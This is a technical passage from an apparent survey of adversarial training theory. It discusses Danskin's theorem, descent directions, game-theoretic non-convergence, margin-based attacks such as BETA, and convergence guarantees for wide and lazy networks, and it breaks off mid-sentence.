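No weighted average of the gradients gₘ is shorter than v, so moving from v a little way towards any gₘ cannot shorten it. This implies v·gₘ ≥ ‖v‖² for every m. A small step against v therefore lowers the loss for all M sets of adversarial examples at once, unless v is zero, in which case no direction does.

In the two-parameter example, the weighted averages of the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) form a vertical line segment. The shortest of these averages is (1, 0), which weights the two gradients equally, so DDi takes the good step. In the one-parameter example at θ = 0, the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, so DDi correctly finds no descent direction.

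The guarantee covers only the adversarial examples that the algorithm has collected. If an input has two maximisers and each run is equally likely to reach either one, ten runs miss one of them with probability 1/512. Batches are harder to cover, because if each of 128 inputs has two maximisers, there are 2¹²⁸ ways to choose one for every input, and DDi considers M of them. By the earlier count, DDi with a 7-step attack and M = 10 would also take about 80 times as much computation as ordinary training.

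### What happened when people trained with it

Latorre and colleagues first compared DDi with PGD on a synthetic problem and found that DDi gave better directions. Cevher's lecture slides plot both methods over 50 iterations on that problem and over 200 epochs (passes over the training data) on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report an advantage for DDi over PGD only in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. In these networks, robustness rose faster with DDi early in training, and training was more stable. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using its mean and variance over the batch, so during training a change to one input can affect the loss on the others. Smooth activations matter because Danskin's theorem requires a continuous gradient, which ReLU units do not provide.

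PGD training still did better than DDi in networks with both ReLU units and batch normalisation, a combination that is very common in image classifiers. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this result. The experiments therefore support the theory where its assumptions hold, but they give little reason to think that the flaw in the corollary is what limits standard adversarial training.

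Besides choosing a different direction from PGD training, DDi rescales every gradient to the same length. Raina, Cevher and colleagues found that this rescaling can make a model look more robust than it is. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, then attacked it by replacing words. The table includes two of their attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, and the model's average confidence on unattacked reviews, where confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts.

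| Training method | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 26.7% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.5% | 61.1% |

When PGD gets the same gradient rescaling as DDi, it slightly outperforms DDi, which otherwise looks far better. Even ordinary training with rescaled gradients gets most of the benefit. The apparent gain comes from overconfidence. When the predicted probability is almost exactly 1, replacing a word barely changes it, so the attack has no usable signal for choosing replacements. Raina and colleagues produced the same effect without retraining by dividing an ordinary model's output scores by a small constant, which makes the model more confident but leaves every prediction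 unchanged. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when they corrected the confidence before attacking.

These results are for text, and they don't show that the CIFAR-10 result has the same cause. But they suggest that a fair test of DDi should compare it with PGD training that uses rescaled gradients, and should check the models' confidence before attacking them.

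### Exact ties are rare, but near ties have a similar effect

Mądry and colleagues recognised that ReLU units break the smoothness condition of Danskin's theorem. They argued that the gradient is discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, so training will never land on these points in practice.

If the loss meets Danskin's conditions, a similar argument shows that the corollary is true at almost every θ, even if the maximiser is not unique. Under these conditions φ is locally Lipschitz, which means that its slope stays bounded near any point, and it is therefore differentiable almost everywhere. Where φ is differentiable, its slope along −h is minus its slope along h. By Danskin's formula, the largest and smallest values of h·∇g over the maximisers must then be equal for every h, so all maximisers have the same gradient. The corollary can fail only where maximisers have different gradients.

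Unfortunately, optimisers don't visit points at random. The minimum of |θ| is exactly at its kink. In the two-peak example that ended the previous section, the best value, t = −0.25, is the one that makes the peaks equally high, and a step based on either peak raises the robust loss. More generally, if the robust loss on a single example has a minimum where the maximiser is unique, the gradient at that maximiser must be zero. If no maximiser has a zero gradient, every minimum is therefore a tie. (The average over many examples can also reach a minimum without ties, because gradients from different examples can cancel.)

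The attack seeks out special points too, which weakens the reply about ReLU units. Suppose the loss is

$$g(\theta,\delta)=1-\max(0,\delta-\theta)-\max(0,\theta-\delta),$$

which equals 1 − |δ − θ|. For any θ in the perturbation set, the maximiser is δ = θ, exactly where both units switch and the gradient does not exist. Inputs of this kind have measure zero, but a perfect attack finds one every time.

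A near tie between peaks can also make a step raise the robust loss, unless the step is very small. If the two-parameter example starts at (0, 0.01) instead of the origin, the only maximiser is δ = 1, so minus its gradient is a descent direction. With η = 0.001, the robust loss falls from 0.02 to 0.015. With η = 0.1, it rises to 0.28, because the step overshoots the kink. Any η above about 0.013 raises the loss. Whether the maximiser is unique therefore matters less than how close the other peaks are in height, and how far apart their gradients point, relative to the step size.

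Some evidence suggests that trained networks have several loss peaks of similar height. Cevher found that attacks from different starting points reach clearly different perturbations with similar losses, and concluded that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack, the maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the box. The loss was lower halfway between them, which suggests separate peaks rather than one broad plateau.

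However, these measurements compare perturbations and their losses, whereas the corollary depends on gradients with respect to the network's parameters. Very different perturbations can give the same gradient. The first layer of the robust MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and each compares single pixels with a threshold. If no allowed change can raise a pixel above the threshold, these filters output zero for it. An image with such pixels has infinitely many maximisers, but those that differ only in these pixels give the same training step. To find out how often the corollary fails in practice, one would have to compare the parameter gradients at the different peaks.

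Some convergence theorems avoid the problem by assumption. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that the loss is strongly concave in the input near each data point, which makes the maximiser unique.

### When the attack finds only a local maximum

Danskin's theorem requires a global maximiser, but a PGD attack may stop at a local one. Mądry and colleagues addressed this by restricting the perturbation set to a smaller set S′ in which the local maximum is global. By the theorem, a training step on that input then lowers the robust loss against an adversary confined to S′. They conclude that training lowers the loss at this particular adversarial example, "thus making progress towards a robust model".

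The first part is correct for a small enough step, apart from possible ties within S′. But lowering the maximum over S′ can raise the maximum over S. This happens in the two-peak example if S′ is the right half of the interval, because each step on the right peak lowers the maximum over S′ but raises the left peak, which lies outside S′. The argument would work if the attack eventually reached every high peak often enough for training to lower it, but Danskin's theorem doesn't guarantee that.

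Liang and colleagues use a more general version of Danskin's theorem that covers non-smooth networks. In this version, a single true maximiser is enough to obtain one element of the "subdifferential" of φ, a set of vectors that replaces the gradient at kinks. For the function |θ| at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1. A step against one of these vectors need not lower the loss, but such steps can still lead to the minimum.

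### Progress without descent at every step

In the two-parameter example, training on δ = 1 from the origin moves the parameters to (−η, −2η) and raises the robust loss from 0 to 3η. The only maximiser is now δ = −1, with gradient (1, −2), so the next step moves the parameters to (−2η, 0), where the robust loss is −2η. Training on one maximiser at a time therefore zigzags across the kink, but each pair of steps ends at the same point as two steps of length η along DDi's direction, (−1, 0).

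This is typical of subgradient methods, which take steps against any element of the subdifferential. The theory is simplest when the loss is convex in θ for every fixed δ. Cevher notes that the subdifferential then consists of the gradients at the maximisers and all their weighted averages. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest robust loss and let u be the gradient at a true maximiser δ̄. Then

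$$\phi(\theta^*)\ \ge\ g(\theta^*,\bar\delta)\ \ge\ g(\theta,\bar\delta)+u\cdot(\theta^*-\theta)\ =\ \phi(\theta)+u\cdot(\theta^*-\theta).$$

The first inequality holds because φ is a maximum, and the second because a convex function never falls below its tangent. It follows that a step of size η against u satisfies

$$\lVert\theta-\eta u-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2-2\eta\,\big(\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^*)\big)+\eta^2\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

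If η is small enough, the parameters get closer to the solution even on steps that raise the robust loss. Suppose training starts within a distance D of θ* and no gradient is longer than G. With η = D/(G√T), summing the inequality over T steps shows that the lowest robust loss reached is within DG/√T of the minimum. For example, with D = 10 and G = 1, 10,000 steps are enough to bring it within 0.1 of the minimum.

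The same calculation shows that if an imperfect attack always finds a loss within e of the true maximum, the bound becomes DG/√T + e, so errors in the attack do not build up from one step to the next. The extra e can be unavoidable. In the single-ReLU example of Liang and colleagues, where the loss is convex in θ, training stays exactly e above the minimum.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so this result doesn't apply directly. In 2018, Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved a weaker result for "weakly convex" functions, which become convex when a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² is added. For these functions, subgradient steps of suitable size eventually come close to a nearly stationary point, even if the loss rises on some steps. The robust loss of a network with smooth activations is weakly convex on any bounded region of parameters, provided that its gradient doesn't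 change too abruptly. Ordinary non-convex training can be expected to do about as well, but the stationary point may still have a high robust loss. The result also requires true worst-case inputs and generally excludes ReLU networks, because their loss can have kinks that point upwards.

Training in batches can also help. Suppose a batch contains 100 examples, all with the loss from the two-parameter example, and random starts send each attack to either maximiser with equal probability. At the origin, the average gradient is then (1, s), where s has a standard deviation of 0.2. A step against this gradient lowers the robust loss whenever s lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens about 99% of the time. This works only if the attacks divide fairly evenly. If three quarters of them reach the same maximiser, the average gradient is (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the step raises the robust loss by η.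 Momentum can have a similar effect to batching because it updates the parameters using a running average of recent gradients.

Cevher remarks that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". Mądry and colleagues' training loss fell steadily, which is consistent with this. For CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply each time they reduced the step size. Smaller steps would shrink a zigzag across kinks in the loss, but they also reduce the noise from random batches, which causes similar drops in ordinary training. The drops therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from smaller zigzags.

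## Models in which a perfect attack still does not give a robust classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step solves the inner problem exactly by finding the true maximum of the loss. Adversarial training can still fail if the classifier reacts too strongly to each attack. Another problem with three or more classes is that the network may correctly classify the highest-loss input in a perturbation box but misclassify another input in the same box.

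### A linear game with robust and non-robust features

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies overreaction in a game between an adversary and a linear classifier. Each input has several features and a label y of 1 or −1. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The adversary can change every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. All other features are robust.

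The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and its training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta))\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin y w·(x + δ) reaches 1. The second term keeps the weights small. The worst perturbation moves each feature by ε in the direction that reduces the margin, so δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ). This perturbation depends only on the class for a given w, so the attack shifts every input in a class by the same amount.

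Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as alternating best responses. In each round, the adversary picks the worst perturbation for the current weights. The classifier then retrains until its weights are optimal for that fixed perturbation.

Suppose there are two features with means 2 and 0.5, and ε = 1. If both weights start positive, the attack lowers the means to 1 and −0.5. The weak feature now points to the wrong class, so retraining gives it a negative weight. The next attack therefore raises its mean to 1.5, and retraining makes its weight positive again. The attack after that lowers the mean back to −0.5, and the cycle repeats forever.

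If the features have no noise and λ is small, the weights alternate between (0.8, −0.4) and about (0.31, 0.46). Both sets of weights still classify every attacked input correctly, but their worst-case margins are only 0.20 and 0.08. The weights (1, 0), which don't use the weak feature, have a worst-case margin of 1.

A second weak feature with mean 0.5 is enough to destroy robustness completely:

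| Feature means after the attack | Weights after retraining | Margin without attack | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| (1, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) | 0.64 | −0.09 |

In every round, the classifier classifies all inputs correctly when they are unperturbed and incorrectly when they are attacked. The weights (1, 0, 0) would classify all of them correctly, with or without the attack.

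### The non-convergence theorem

Balcan and colleagues prove that the sign reversal is general. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and vice versa. The squared change in the weights between rounds is therefore at least the total squared weight on the non-robust features, so the weights can converge only if that total goes to zero.

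Their main theorem gives conditions under which it doesn't. The data have one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features whose means lie between 0 and ε/2. Let m be the length of the vector of weak means, and let σ ≥ 1 be at least as large as every feature's standard deviation. In its simplified form, the condition is

$$p<1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{\sigma}{m}+\frac{\lambda}{2m^2}\Big)-\tfrac12\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}.$$

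If this condition holds, the classifier puts at least a fixed share of its squared weight on non-robust features in every round, and the weights never converge. The last term requires a large λ, and the other terms then require a large m (many weak features). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the noise-free example above cycles with a small λ and only one or two weak features.

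### The equilibrium and the closed-form attack

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier gives zero weight to all non-robust features. If a non-robust feature had positive weight wᵢ, the adversary would reduce the feature's average contribution to the margin to wᵢ(μᵢ − ε), which is at most zero. Dropping the feature would then reduce the second term of the objective without raising the expected hinge loss.

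In the three-feature example, the equilibrium weights are (1, 0, 0). At equilibrium, the adversary lowers the strong feature by the full allowance of 1 but each weak feature by only 0.5, which makes the weak means zero, so retraining gives the weak features no weight. When their weights are zero, every change to the weak features is equally good for the adversary, but few of these changes lead retraining to the same weights. If the attack does not change the weak features, as happens with the formula −yε sign(wᵢ) at zero weight, retraining gives them positive weights and the cycle starts again. Alternating best responses can therefore move away from the robust classifier even if training starts there.

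For this game there is a simple remedy. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

which contains the same ε‖w‖₁ term as the closed form for logistic regression. Balcan and colleagues call minimising it "optimal adversarial training". The objective is convex, so gradient descent with suitable steps converges, and they prove that its minimiser also gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The difference from best responses is that the attack now changes with the weights during the minimisation. A positive weight on a feature with mean 0.5 adds 0.5 per unit to the average margin and costs 1 per unit, so it is never worthwhile.

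Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with the closed-form method on synthetic data with one strong feature, correct 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01, standard deviation 0.01 and ε = 0.02. The weak features together identify the label almost perfectly, because their sum is about 45 standard deviations from zero. If the classifier gives them positive weights, however, an attack can move that sum equally far to the wrong side of zero. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unperturbed data and 0% under attack. The closed-form method reached 70% on both, the most that the strong feature allows. These settings do not satisfy the theorem's condition (m is 0.45, so the right-hand side is negative for every λ), but the weights from alternating training still fluctuated throughout.

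Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 80% for the closed-form method and 20% for alternating training. Alternating training changed the weights almost three times as much per round. At ε = 96/255 the accuracies were about 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both were zero.

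### Real training takes smaller steps

PGD adversarial training takes one gradient step against each attack and then computes a new attack, instead of retraining the network to optimality each time. This difference determines the outcome in the linear game. If no weight is exactly zero, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient of the hinge loss with the attack held fixed equals the gradient of the closed-form objective, so a step against a fresh attack is the same as a gradient step on that objective.

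In the three-feature example with a learning rate of 0.01, each step lowers a positive weak weight by 0.005 and raises a negative one by 0.015. Once a weak weight reaches zero, it stays within 0.015 of zero. The strong weight grows by 0.01 per step until the hinge loss reaches zero, with the weights near (1, 0, 0). The attack still reverses direction repeatedly, but the weights now move only slightly in response.

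Balcan and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment on MNIST that varied the number of gradient steps per attack. With one step, alternating training and the closed-form method had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, the accuracy of alternating training was 10 percentage points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three, while the closed-form method improved slightly with more steps. The one-step result is expected from the equality of the gradients, although Balcan and colleagues describe it as surprising.

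*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar contrast between two versions of adversarial training. The perturbations have Euclidean length at most α, and some linear classifier separates the two classes by a distance γ greater than α. In the first version, each round adds new adversarial examples to the training set and retrains until the classifier fits all of them. Even with exact attacks, the number of rounds before the classifier is robust can be exponential in the number of features. In the second version, each round takes one gradient step on fresh adversarial examples. The robust loss after t steps is at most of order (ln t)²/t, and the number of steps needed to separate the classes by α is polynomial in 1/(γ − α).

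The exponential result assumes that retraining may return any classifier that fits the collection, including the worst one. Choosing a better classifier can avoid the problem. In the three-feature game, retraining on the attacks from both rows of the table together immediately gives the weights (1, 0, 0), because minimising ‖w‖ selects the classifier with the largest margin.

The cycles in these models are therefore a reason not to fit a classifier too closely to one set of adversarial examples, for instance by generating them once and training on them for many updates. They are weaker evidence of a problem in the standard training loop. A large learning rate could cause some of the same overshooting in a neural network, but neither linear model shows how much.

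### Whether an equilibrium exists at all

If alternating best responses do settle, the final classifier and adversary form a Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point when one player's gain is the other's loss. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their version of the game has no such equilibrium when the classifier and the adversary are both deterministic. This does not contradict the equilibrium in the linear game, because the two adversaries behave differently. Balcan and colleagues explain that the adversary of Pinot and colleagues leaves an input alone if changing it would not alter the prediction, whereas the adversary in the linear game perturbs every input.

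Without an equilibrium, the order of play matters, and the player who moves second has an advantage. The minimax problem can still have a solution, as in the earlier example with loss (x − y)².

Randomisation can remove the adversary's advantage of moving second. Suppose the adversary can make one of two changes to an input, and the defender has two classifiers, one that fails on the first change and one that fails on the second. If the defender commits to either classifier, the adversary can choose the change that makes it fail. If the defender instead picks a classifier by a coin flip after the adversary has moved, either change succeeds only half the time. If the adversary also flips a coin, neither side can do better. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that when both sides may randomise, the order of play no longer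 affects the value of the game, so approximate equilibria always exist. They then studied how to train a finite mixture of classifiers.

Pinot and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier in their game, some randomised classifier performs better. On CIFAR-10, their randomised defence had 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The benefit depends on the adversary not knowing the outcome of the random choice. In the coin-flip example, an adversary who can submit the same input repeatedly will soon succeed.

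### The highest loss need not be an error

In the linear game, the adversary maximises the same loss that the classifier minimises. But people usually want to reduce the number of errors, and cross-entropy is only a surrogate for that. In a paper that shares its title with Cevher's talk, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing the number of errors with cross-entropy is safe for the classifier but not for the attack.

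Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is never below the error count, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Minimising this upper bound in training is reasonable, because errors must be rare when the bound is small. But an attack that maximises it may not find an error, because the bound can be large where the network classifies the input correctly.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an input can be changed in only two ways. The first change gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others 0.0989. The loss is −log 0.11, about 2.21, but the network is correct because the true class still has the highest probability. The second change gives the true class 0.4 and one other class 0.6. The loss is only 0.92, but the network is wrong. An attack that finds the true maximum of the cross-entropy picks the first change, so the input appears safe.

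With two classes this cannot happen, because the loss exceeds log 2 exactly when the network is wrong. With K classes, a maximum loss below log 2 rules out errors, and a loss above log K guarantees one, since the true class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one. Between these values, the maximum loss doesn't determine whether an error exists. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and to 4.61 for a hundred.

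Robey and colleagues also give an example with a continuous perturbation set. The input has two coordinates and starts at (0, −1), and the three classes have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is correct. The adversary may move the input a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) causes an error, with scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, even though the loss is only 0.92. Cross-entropy depends on the true class's score relative to both other classes together, whereas an error requires only one of them to score higher than the true class.

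### What the mismatch does to training

If training makes the robust loss small, few inputs can have adversarial examples, as the earlier calculation with a robust loss of 0.01 showed. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that using a surrogate in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" of robustness is therefore too strong. The guarantee does become weak or empty when the robust loss stays moderately high.

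The mismatch can also delay progress without preventing it. In the ten-class example, training first reduces the loss on the perturbation where it is 2.21. If the loss on the other perturbation stays at 0.92 and the first loss falls below that, the attack switches to the perturbation that causes the real error. A network that cannot reduce the first loss that far may never train on the error.

### A different objective for the attack

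To fix this, Robey and colleagues propose giving the two sides different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. Let f(x)ⱼ be the network's score for class j. For each wrong class j, the attack uses the "negative margin"

$$M_j(\delta)=f(x+\delta)_j-f(x+\delta)_y,$$

which is positive when class j beats the true class. The attack looks for the perturbation and the wrong class that make this quantity largest. If the maximum is positive, it has found an error, and if the maximum is negative, no error exists in the perturbation set. The classifier then minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation that the attack returns. Like the usual robust loss, this objective is an upper bound on the worst-case error count after division by log 2. It is never higher than the robust loss, because it evaluates cross-entropy at one allowed point instead of at the maximum.

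Their algorithm, Best Targeted Attack or BETA, approximates this as follows:

1. For each wrong class, start from its own perturbation in the box.
2. Take T gradient-based steps to raise the negative margin of that class, and project back into the box after each step.
3. Compare the final margins and return the perturbation with the highest one.

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) updates the network on the cross-entropy at this perturbation. The theory assumes that each maximisation is exact, but the margin of a neural network isn't concave in the input, so BETA can get stuck just as PGD can. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies holding the perturbation fixed during the update, because the perturbation doesn't maximise cross-entropy. The perturbation moves as the parameters change, and this can affect the training objective as much as the parameters do directly.

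### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ε = 8/255 and attacked them with FGSM, PGD, BETA and APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Since each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the table uses the lowest result for each network. TRADES and MART modify the loss used in PGD training. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images, and "last" is the network at the end of training.

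| Training method (attack steps) | Accuracy without attack, best | Lowest robust accuracy, best | Lowest robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES (10) | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART (10) | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT (5) | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT (10) | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT (20) | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

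With 10 steps, the best BETA-AT checkpoint is less than one point more robust than the best PGD checkpoint and slightly less robust than MART's, but it is more accurate than both on unattacked images. BETA-AT and PGD differ much more at the end of training. PGD training leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. Its last checkpoint was between 1.7 and 6.8 points less robust than its best, depending on the attack, while the drop for BETA-AT was at most 1.4 points under any attack.

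Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting. But BETA-AT also runs nine attacks per image instead of one and chooses among their results, so the extra search could contribute to the result. A comparison with PGD training that uses nine restarts would help test this. It would also help to train on a two-class problem, where the mismatch does not exist. If robust overfitting still occurs there, the mismatch cannot be its only cause.

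The nine attacks make training slow. If each attack step adds one pass, as counted earlier, BETA-AT with 10 steps needs 91 passes per update, compared with 11 for PGD training. With 100 classes and the same number of steps, BETA-AT would need 991. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that it is much slower than PGD training and TRADES.

When used to test nine leading finished CIFAR-10 models, BETA ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on average, and its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 points higher. This supports the use of margins, but it doesn't show that BETA is better than other margin-based attacks. The targeted form of APGD, which AutoAttack already includes, also works on one wrong class at a time. With the same 30 steps, it matched BETA on one model and was very slightly stronger on the other eight.

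### Cheaper attacks that combine losses

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity try to get the benefit of margins without a separate attack for every class. They start APGD with cross-entropy and then switch to the difference of logits ratio (DLR). This loss divides the gap between the highest wrong score and the true score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so the kind of overconfidence that Raina and colleagues found does not shrink its gradient in the same way.

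An improved version of the hybrid attack first pushes the input away from an unpromising class, the one with the tenth-highest score, for a few steps. The table shows accuracy under each attack on networks of the same architecture, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset (classes) | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Improved hybrid | Targeted |
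|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN (10) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

The improved hybrid comes within 0.7 points of the targeted attack on all four datasets, and the targeted attack took five to seven times as long. Attacking with cross-entropy alone overestimates robust accuracy by at least 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.2 on Tiny ImageNet. The mismatch should cause a larger error when there are more classes, because the uncertain range of losses widens with log K, but the datasets and networks also differ in other ways.

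Cross-entropy is still useful at the start of the attack. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity reversed the order of the two losses, the attack became weaker on every dataset, leaving 69.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to cross-entropy's strong initial gradients. MOS-Attack, a 2025 method they cite, optimises several losses at the same time. In their own experiments, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked networks that others had trained, so it remains open whether training on hybrid attacks would make a network more robust, or reduce robust overfitting with less computation than BETA-AT.

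## Convergence guarantees and the conditions they need

Several theorems prove that adversarial training can reach a low loss even though the loss is generally not convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation. Each relies on another condition, such as a very wide network, a loss that is concave around each data point, or linearly separable data. How much a theorem implies for practical training depends on whether real networks and data meet its condition and on which loss it bounds.

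### Very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyse a ReLU network with H trained layers of m units each. After every gradient step, their algorithm projects each layer's weights back to within R/√m of their random starting values. Let A be the attack, L_A(θ) the average training loss at the inputs that the attack returns, and ρ(θ) the robust loss on the training set. For d inputs, the theorem requires a width m of at least order

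$$\max\!\Big(\frac{R^{9}H^{16}}{\tau^{7}},\ d^{2}\Big).$$

With high probability, training then reaches parameters θₜ, within about R²H²/τ² steps, for which

$$L_A(\theta_t)\ \le\ \min_{\theta\ \text{near}\ \theta_0}\rho(\theta)+\tau .$$

The minimum is taken over all weights within the allowed distance of the starting values θ₀. The required width is extreme, at about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer for R = 1, three layers and τ = 0.1 if the unknown constant is 1. Halving τ multiplies this width by 128.

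The proof relies on such a wide network being almost linear in its weights near their initial values. For any fixed input, the loss is then almost convex in the weights, so the earlier argument for subgradient steps on convex losses nearly applies. The argument still works with a weak attack, because the loss of the best parameters θ* is at most ρ(θ*) at any allowed input the attack produces.

For the same reason, the theorem bounds only the loss under the attack used in training. If training uses PGD, the theorem guarantees low loss on the training examples when the same PGD attack perturbs them. The theorem also covers an attack that returns every input unchanged, in which case it guarantees low ordinary training loss but not robustness. Gao and colleagues list extending the guarantee to other attacks as an open problem.

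The bound is also relative to the lowest robust loss near the starting weights, which might itself be high. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues prove that this lowest loss can be made small, but they assume that an infinitely wide network of this kind can fit the data robustly. The radius R needed to reach a small loss, and therefore the width, can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) reports that Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues later made the requirement polynomial for ReLU networks.

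Gao and colleagues also give a reason robust networks may need to be larger. They use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family that can fit any labelling of any n well-separated points needs a VC dimension of only about n, and some networks can do this with a number of parameters proportional to n. If the family must also be correct in a ball around each point, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd, where d is the input dimension. For 60,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. This requirement is for fitting every possible data set, and a particular data set may need much less.

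### Networks that stay too close to their starting weights

Keeping the weights near their random starting values makes the optimisation tractable, but it can rule out robustness. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, where each hidden unit's weights stay within C/√m of their starting values for a fixed constant C. For any given input of length 1, with high probability over the random start, a single gradient step of length on the order of 1/√d flips the prediction of every such network. On any distribution of such inputs, the error rate under attack is at least 90%.

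At random initialization, the network's score is of order 1, while the gradient of the score with respect to the input has length of order √d. Moving the input by about 1/√d along this gradient therefore changes the score by about 1, which is enough to change its sign. Weights that stay this close to their initial values cannot change the score or the gradient's length much. The result covers every network in this region, whether or not it was trained adversarially.

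The theorem requires the network's width to be between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants, where d is the number of inputs. If the constants are 1, these limits are about 9 million and 141 for 784 inputs, so no width qualifies. The upper limit doesn't exceed the lower one until d is about 3 million. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for networks of ordinary size.

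Wang and colleagues ran PGD adversarial training on the digits 0 and 1, with images scaled to length 1, and projected the weights back into the lazy region after each step. With 1,000 hidden units and C = 10, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images. They then fixed the perturbation length at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Networks whose weights could move slightly more than 25/√m became completely robust to PGD, but lowering this limit quickly reduced robust accuracy to zero.

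Wang and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier assumed by Gao and colleagues may not exist. But the two results need not conflict, because the lazy regime keeps C fixed as d grows, whereas R may grow exponentially with d. The two-layer network of Gao and colleagues also starts with its units in pairs that cancel exactly, so its score and input gradient are zero for every input. Wang and colleagues call this difference "potentially unimportant", but their proof depends on the large starting gradient that the pairing removes.

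The conflict does matter, however, with an ordinary random start and a fixed radius. If 90% of inputs have an adversarial example, the robust cross-entropy loss with two classes is at least 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. A classifier that gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on every input, so a guarantee of coming close to the best network in the region would be of little use.

### The first-order stationary condition

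A guarantee for the true robust loss has to take account of the attack's errors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how far an attack is from convergence with a quantity they call the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If the attack has reached the perturbation δ, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input there, the FOSC value is

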